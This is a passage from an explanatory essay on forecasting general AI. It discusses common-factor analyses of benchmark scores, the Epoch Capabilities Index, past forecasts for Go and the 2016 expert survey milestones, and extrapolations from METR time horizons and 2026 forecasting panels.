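| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

A large common factor remains in each case. Zhu's estimate of the drop is compatible with anything from no drop to about 33 percentage points. His 96 configurations include some models more than once, at different reasoning settings. When he counted each model only once, the drop was 24 points.

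The corrected figures are closer to what a forecaster needs. They show that a model that is better at mathematics than others of its time is usually better at other things too. But the correction can also remove the effect of shared causes, which the forecaster is looking for. Later models have better training methods, and a new method may improve every ability.

Model size is another real reason abilities improve together, since a larger network can do better at almost everything. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of weights in a model and its general factor score, with the score rising less with size among the larger models. Anyone who bases a forecast on size also has to predict how long developers will keep building larger models.

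Models also learn from much of the same internet text, and Krakauer notes that laboratories train their models to do well on known benchmarks. Suppose ten companies buy practice material for the same ten tests. The richest company can buy the most for every test, so its model will probably lead on all ten. Scores on the different tests will be highly correlated even if practice for one test never helps with another.

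Some models in these samples are near copies of others. Many entries on the leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues used are fine-tuned or merged versions of a few base models, so counting them separately makes the results look more certain than they are. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and discarded most of them, largely for this reason.

Even perfect data couldn't prove that a single ability exists. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a common factor can appear when each test draws on many small, unrelated abilities, because different tests draw on some of the same ones. Suppose there are 100 such abilities, equally important, and each of three tests uses a random 70 of them. Any two tests will share about 49, so their correlation will be about 49/70, or 0.7. The first component will account for 80% of the variance, as in the first example, although there is no general ability.

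### One ability or many

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor in AI models. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can raise only that ability, and when they succeed, the model gets better at everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and each requires its own work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers fund work on all the abilities.

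Benchmark scores would look much the same in a deep world and a contingent world, but a forecaster should interpret them differently. In a deep world, a sudden advance in mathematics is good evidence that models will soon be better at medicine and at planning a wedding, even if nobody trains them for either. In a contingent world, the advance is mainly evidence that developers have invested in mathematics. To predict progress in medicine, the forecaster would need to know whether developers are also investing in medicine and whether enough suitable training data exists.

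General AI could still arrive in a contingent world. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to how many tasks developers can cover, and expects broad improvement as long as growth and investment fund it. But progress would slow on all tasks if the money ran out, and tasks nobody wanted to fund would improve little.

AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, which fits the contingent view. Early language models fit the deep view better, because training on ordinary web text let them outperform specialised programs at one language task after another. Epoch AI counts the Claude models' distinct profile of abilities as slight evidence for the contingent view. It considers the amount developers spend on specialised training data stronger evidence, although they might spend as much even if the resulting skills carried over well to other tasks.

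Experiments that change a model's training are better evidence than correlations, because they can show what causes an improvement. The reinforcement learning experiments found that training in one subject helped with some others but not all, which suggests that abilities improve together only to some extent. Pretraining probably produces much of what the abilities have in common, while later training adds skills that are more separate from each other.

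As a further test, Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether the models with the highest general scores also do best on it. As with tests of Goertzel's view, it is hard to know what is new to a model. Benchmarks that the best models do badly on also attract more attention, which could make abilities look less connected than they are.

Zhu tried something similar with existing benchmarks, hiding the scores on one and predicting them from the other eleven. He was mainly interested in four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or tasks with several steps and tools. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the differences between models on these four, and a prediction from three factors explained 81%. The advantage of three factors disappeared with another family of prediction methods, which fitted the data less well.

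One number is therefore enough to predict most of a model's results on this kind of work. But the other three work benchmarks were always among the eleven, so exam scores alone might have predicted less. The result doesn't favour the deep view either, since developers who pay to improve every skill would also produce models whose scores are easy to predict from one another.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

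The agreement between benchmarks is Epoch AI's reason for combining them into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index covers 41 benchmarks and uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model gets one number for its capability, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, s:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score 27%, and one with a capability of 150 should score 73%. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results.

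This makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. A model from 2021 and one from 2026 may have no benchmark in common, but models released between them were tested on some of the older benchmarks and some of the newer ones, and those results put both on the same scale. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum.

Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the record in November 2026 as 174, for Claude Fable 5.2. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version of the calculation that estimates uncertainty better.

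The index is useful for tracking overall progress, but it can't show whether abilities improve together, because its formula gives each model a single capability value. The index could rise even if models improved quickly at programming and not at all at vision. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field, and it publishes separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cyber security.

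### People and models on the same scale

A single scale works much less well when it includes people as well as models. Most people find the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 easy but score about as well on GPQA's postgraduate science questions as they would by guessing. Many language models have shown the opposite pattern. A single scale gives each benchmark one difficulty, so it can't make the puzzles easier than the science questions for people but harder for models.

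In August 2026, researchers tried to solve this by extending the index to four abilities and adding groups of human test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. The four abilities that emerged were abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge, agentic work and performance on the older question-answering tests. The best models were ahead of every human group in scientific knowledge. They were probably ahead of the average adult but behind experts at abstract puzzles, and close to a skilled non-specialist at agentic work.

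These placements are rough. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, so the researchers had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as non-specialists at everything. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs of the calculation placed the human groups differently. People scored higher than the models on the older question-answering tests, but nobody had given those tests to the newest models. The results also predate GPT-6 Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3.

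The four scales still help explain why exam results mislead people about AI. A person who can answer postgraduate physics questions can almost certainly solve a children's picture puzzle, because the two abilities go together in people. Among models, the common factor predicts which model will do better at the puzzle, but not whether any of them will do as well as a child.

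## How forecasts based on narrow advances have turned out

Many forecasts from the mid-2010s can now be checked because the dates they gave have passed. Go is the easiest case to check because people agree on what counts as beating a champion.

### AlphaGo and the forecasts for Go

Before it played Lee Sedol in March 2016, AlphaGo won all five formal games against Fan Hui, the European champion. People at DeepMind and elsewhere said experts had expected such a result to take at least another decade. One of those experts was Rémi Coulom, who designed Crazy Stone, a leading Go program of the time.

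Miles Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), an essay from the day before the match with Lee, doubted that experts had agreed on this. He knew of no careful survey of opinion on computer Go, and some people had been more optimistic. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, told him in 2015 that a superhuman Go program was at most five years away. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted that they would overtake people in four years, which was off by one year.

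Muehlhauser cites a review of old technology forecasts which found that extending measured trends usually worked better than asking experts. Yamashita's forecast is an example, but Yamashita predicted strength at Go from past strength at Go, so he did not have to assume any link between Go and other abilities.

Brundage also argued that AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs was smaller than it looked, because much of it came from hardware. The largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program he could find. The smallest version, with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. Extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, roughly the difference between an amateur and a professional.

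DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on a rival program. Facebook's program had risen by two or three ranks in a few months, so Go programs were already improving quickly. AlphaGo differed from its predecessors in the size and equipment of its team as well as in its methods.

This is a reason to be less impressed by AlphaGo's methods, but it doesn't imply that progress elsewhere will be slow. If staff and hardware could produce a Go champion, they might produce similar results in other well-defined tasks. Brundage accepted this. He extrapolated from the relation between hardware and playing strength to the match's longer thinking time, and estimated that AlphaGo's rating would be close to Lee's. He gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning, and it won four games out of five.

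Brundage did not draw the same conclusion about general AI. He thought researchers had mostly demonstrated "general approaches for building narrow systems". General systems would also need transfer learning, which had not yet had a success comparable to AlphaGo. Transfer was also hard to forecast. In a set of short-term predictions that he later scored himself, Brundage had given "impressive transfer learning" a 70% chance, and he marked it as false after asking experts. His 60% forecast of superhuman play in Labyrinth, a maze game, came true.

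### What researchers expected in 2016

Grace and colleagues ran their first survey in May and June 2016, when AlphaGo's victory was probably fresh in respondents' minds. They invited 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The combined answers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years, by 2025, and an even chance within 45 years. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave it an even chance within 30 years, and those who had studied in North America within 74. Senior and highly cited researchers gave much the same dates as everyone else.

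Each respondent also considered four of the 32 milestones, chosen at random. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-equipped laboratories could do it less than a year after deciding to. As with the HLMI question, half the respondents named years for three given probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for three given periods. Grace's team fitted a curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves.

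The forecasts in this table come from those averages. The years of success, except for the robot race, are the judgements of the blogger Scott Alexander, who checked the list in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*.

| Task | Kind | Forecast | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple algorithms in Python | Language and code | 2024 | 2021 |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | Language | 2024 | 2022 |
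| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | Language | 2026 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | Language | 2026 | 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | Physical | 2022 | Not by 2023 |
| Assemble any Lego set | Physical | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | Physical | 2028 | 2026, in effect |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | Video game | 2019 | Not by 2023 |

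The result for the five-kilometre race is inferred from a half-marathon. The Associated Press, in *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026), reported that a robot built by the phone maker Honor finished the 21 kilometres in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. According to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026), the robot ran without remote control, and the human record is 57 minutes and 20 seconds. At the robot's average pace, five kilometres would take just under 12 minutes, faster than anyone has run that distance.

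Machines managed all four language tasks two to four years earlier than forecast. When Alexander checked, laundry and Angry Birds were overdue and Lego was not yet due. He checked three years ago, so machines may have managed some of these three tasks since.

Levermore (2023) found a similar pattern across the whole list, using only the answers of respondents who had named years. He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had become feasible by February 2023, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. They had given eight tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible by then, and four of these were. The four that were not were folding laundry and three kinds of video-game play. Six of the 24 tasks they had thought less likely had also become feasible, and five of those six involved producing text or code.

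The researchers were therefore about right on the total but expected too much of games and too little of language. This is consistent with their having expected recent progress in games to continue, since the Atari programs and AlphaGo were recent news, but the survey can't prove that this was the reason. Some of the scoring is also debatable, since Levermore did not count the history essay in February 2023 but Alexander did a few months later.

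In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), half the researchers named the years by which they expected AI to write good history essays, and their forecast was 2023. Alexander was amazed, because he thought ChatGPT began writing such essays in exactly that year. The other half gave probabilities, with medians of 25% within ten years and 50% within twenty, which points to 2036, 13 years after Alexander's date.

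Researchers' forecasts were much less accurate when AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with new respondents. They expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although Alexander thinks one had existed since 2019. They also predicted that five other tasks were four to ten years away, but by his account ChatGPT could do them three months later.

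Alexander suspects that many people choose an interval that sounds reasonable, such as six years for a fairly hard task, regardless of the current date. The two surveys were six years apart, and the typical forecast date for a task moved three years later between them. It would have moved six years if people always named the same interval, and not at all if they always named the same date. If he is right, the 2016 panel did well partly because progress happened to match the intervals its members found reasonable.

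Mathematics was an exception. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for AI to prove publishable theorems moved from 2066 to 2037, and the date for it to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, from 2051 to 2027. Models have since reached gold-medal level at the Maths Olympiad, a similar contest for school pupils, so the 2051 forecast was almost certainly much too late.

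### How the date for HLMI moved

The date at which researchers gave HLMI an even chance hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then fell quickly.

| When researchers answered | Even chance of HLMI by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In reporting the 2023 results, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues also give a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. Muehlhauser noticed in 2016 that the typical forecast date had been moving about one year later every year. Since 2022 it has moved earlier.

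Some of the change in forecasts after ChatGPT was justified, because researchers in 2022 had thought that much of what it could do was years away, and sceptics had long described language as a major obstacle. Another victory in a board game would have given them less reason to revise their forecasts. But the forecasts moved 13 years earlier in little more than one year, which suggests that many of the previous answers were rough guesses.

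The gap between the answers about tasks and occupations supports this, as does another contradiction from 2016. Among people who named years, the median respondent expected machines to beat people at every task in 40 years but to be able to do an AI researcher's job in 50.

The change may also partly reflect who answered. *Forecasting AI Progress* went back to the 2016 respondents three years later, but could match only 49 of them across the two surveys.

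Combining the answers to the questions about tasks and occupations gives much later dates than those usually reported. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, a reanalysis of the survey data, puts the median expert's forecast at a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Neither way of presenting the data is clearly right, because nobody knows which question the surveyed researchers understood better.

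### Asking specialists how far their field has come

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Robin Hanson, an economist who worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, describes asking specialists how much of the distance to human ability their own field had covered in the last twenty years, rather than asking them for dates. He wanted them to use the field's boundaries from twenty years earlier, because otherwise they might think mainly of the areas that had since done well.

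If progress continues at the same rate,

years left = (20 / share covered) − 20

At a constant rate, a field that has covered 5% of the distance in twenty years needs 400 years in total, so it has 380 left. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers Hanson collected, and the dates below follow from this calculation.

| Field | Specialist and year | Share covered | Human level |
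|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 2093 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 2192 |
| Reasoning by analogy | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 2392 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | After 3994 |

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* gives a median time from 2020 to human-level AI of 372 years for the fifteen or so specialists Hanson asked, and 36 years for people who answered a similar question in the 2016 survey. Hanson pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. In the 2016 sample, the median was 142 years for the eight people with that much experience and 24 years for those with less than ten years' experience.

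Bergal suggests in *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon* that the difference arises because progress was slow for a long time and then sped up. A researcher who averages over twenty years includes the slow period, while a newcomer sees only the fast one. Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents said that progress in their field was accelerating. Which group's forecasts are more accurate depends on whether the fast period lasts.

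The formula also assumes that each step takes as long as the one before. But if a field's abilities double every five years and it has covered 5% of the distance, it will cover the rest in about 22 years, because 5% needs to double only 4.3 times to reach 100%. Growth in computing makes a steady pace even less plausible. The computing power available to researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in twenty years. If progress depended on similar growth, another 372 years of progress would need about 10^56 times as much computing, far more than any plausible route to general AI would require. Hanson could reply that the bottleneck is ideas, which would make this objection much weaker.

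Progress since then suggests that his dates for language are too late. Cardie's estimate implies human-level language processing in 2093, and Henry Kautz's 2016 estimate of 10% implies 2196. Models passed the human average on SuperGLUE around the end of 2020. They still lacked full human ability, but few people would now say that human-level language processing is 70 years away. In 2017 Thore Husfeldt thought that his field, explanations that people can understand, had covered less than 0.5% of the distance, which implies a wait of almost 4,000 years. Levermore judged that explaining a program's moves in a game, a small part of that field, was feasible by early 2023.

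Hanson's method is still useful for countering a forecast based on only one successful field. Specialists told him that programs for constraint satisfaction problems, such as timetabling, had passed human level twenty years earlier, but that success had done little to improve robotic hands.

### Extrapolating the length of tasks

The best-known extrapolation now uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

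chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model has a 33% chance on an eight-hour task and an 80% chance on a one-hour task.

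In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Several later estimates of the doubling time, including one by the UK AI Security Institute, are close to four months.

METR gave Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026, a horizon of at least 16 hours. Starting from exactly 16 hours in that month, the three doubling times give these dates:

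| Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| Four months | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 196 days | January 2028 | December 2029 |

Even the slowest of these trends reaches a time horizon of one working year before 2030, which is why so many forecasts that general AI will arrive soon use this measure. But METR (May 2026) says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so they can't show whether the trend is continuing. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) had already suggested that the limit might be about eight hours. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which cut recent values by up to 20%. This matters much less, because a 20% cut delays each forecast date by only about a third of the trend's doubling time.

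A trend like this also depends on how fast its inputs grow, as Brundage argued about Go. Bergal noted in 2020 that the computing used in the largest training runs had been growing by a factor of 11.5 a year, mostly because developers spent more. The largest run of 2018 cost around $10 million. At that pace, a single run would have cost about $200 billion, or 1% of the US economy, by 2022, so the growth had to slow. Horizons kept lengthening anyway, which suggests that better methods and longer reasoning made up for some of the slowdown. The philosopher Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027.

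The evidence from other fields is mixed. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that progress on its own hacking tasks was even faster than the earlier trend. But hacking is close to programming, so this is only a small step beyond software. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. GPT-6 Astra still miscounts objects in some pictures that people find easy. A model's horizon for software therefore can't be used as its horizon for everything. The forecast about radiologists failed partly because people treated success at one part of a job as success at the whole job.

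Even within software, a year-long project differs from a long METR task, which a computer or a person must be able to score at the end. A year's work usually includes changing goals and colleagues who disagree about what counts as finished. If models handle these worse than they handle length, they will reach a 2,000-hour horizon on METR's kind of task before they can replace an engineer for a year.

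### Forecasts in 2026

AGI forecasts have swung back and forth in the last two years. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes short timelines after OpenAI's first reasoning models in late 2024, scepticism during 2025, and a return to very short timelines in early 2026. According to the article, AI was "gradually but relentlessly" getting more useful throughout this period. Much of the swing therefore came from how people interpreted the progress.

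AI Futures, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, now also extrapolates how much AI speeds up programming. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff put this speed-up at 1.25 times in one survey and 4 times in another seven months later. The staff may well exaggerate, but if they do so by about the same amount each time, the growth is still real. One forecaster at the group combined several sources and estimated that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months.

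For comparison, the update cites a private estimate that AI makes all AI research labour 1.7 times as productive. By the formula for research time, this is consistent with a fourfold speed-up in programming if programming takes about 55% of researchers' time. AI Futures' approach requires programming skill to carry over to the rest of AI research, but it doesn't require the same models to be good at law or nursing, because automated researchers might build later models that are.

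Other forecasters define a target and estimate its date.

| Forecaster | Target | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI that passes a short list of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI that passes a harder list | October 2032 |
| Surveyed researchers, December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| Superforecasters, April to May 2026 | Better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
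| AI experts, April to May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The condition "if before 2100" matters because the median expert gave only an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that general AI exists. That makes the chance by 2050 roughly 40%, so the experts' even-odds date is later than the table suggests.

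Metaculus's forecast dates depend the least on progress carrying over from measured to unmeasured tasks, because its questions list the tests a system must pass. The easier question includes taking a college entrance exam, interpreting ambiguous sentences and playing a video game. The harder one includes answering expert questions, passing programming interviews and assembling a Lego set. Both also require the system to pass as human in conversation. A developer could prepare a system for each test separately, and it might still be poor at most jobs.

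Metaculus has a fair record of forecasting AI. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record*, its own review of 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones, found that its forecasts clearly beat simple baselines. An independent analysis that Alexander describes also found this, but the advantage was smaller on AI questions than on questions in general. Most of these questions were about events months or a few years away, so the record is weaker evidence about forecasts for 2032.

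The Forecasting Research Institute's target covers every mainly non-physical occupation, including those that no benchmark resembles. Its panel's later dates make sense if the panel expects progress to carry over slowly from programming and exams to other jobs, but the panel may also be too cautious. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But experts could underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be right that it carries over poorly to other work. HLMI requires even more because it includes physical work, yet the researchers surveyed about it, who were a different group, gave an earlier date.

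Some sceptics reject the extrapolation itself. Yann LeCun, who helped to develop convolutional networks, said in September 2026 that language models were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, their ability to complete software tasks, however long, is not evidence that such intelligence is near. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues more moderately that each time a machine masters a task that seemed to require general intelligence, people discover how much the task left out, so the goal moves further away. It predicts that general AI is still decades away.

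This argument fits the history of chess and the Winograd schemas, but sceptics can use it to excuse any missed forecast unless they list the remaining obstacles in advance. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that general AI was about a decade away. People often count him among the sceptics, but his date is earlier than the surveyed researchers' date for HLMI.
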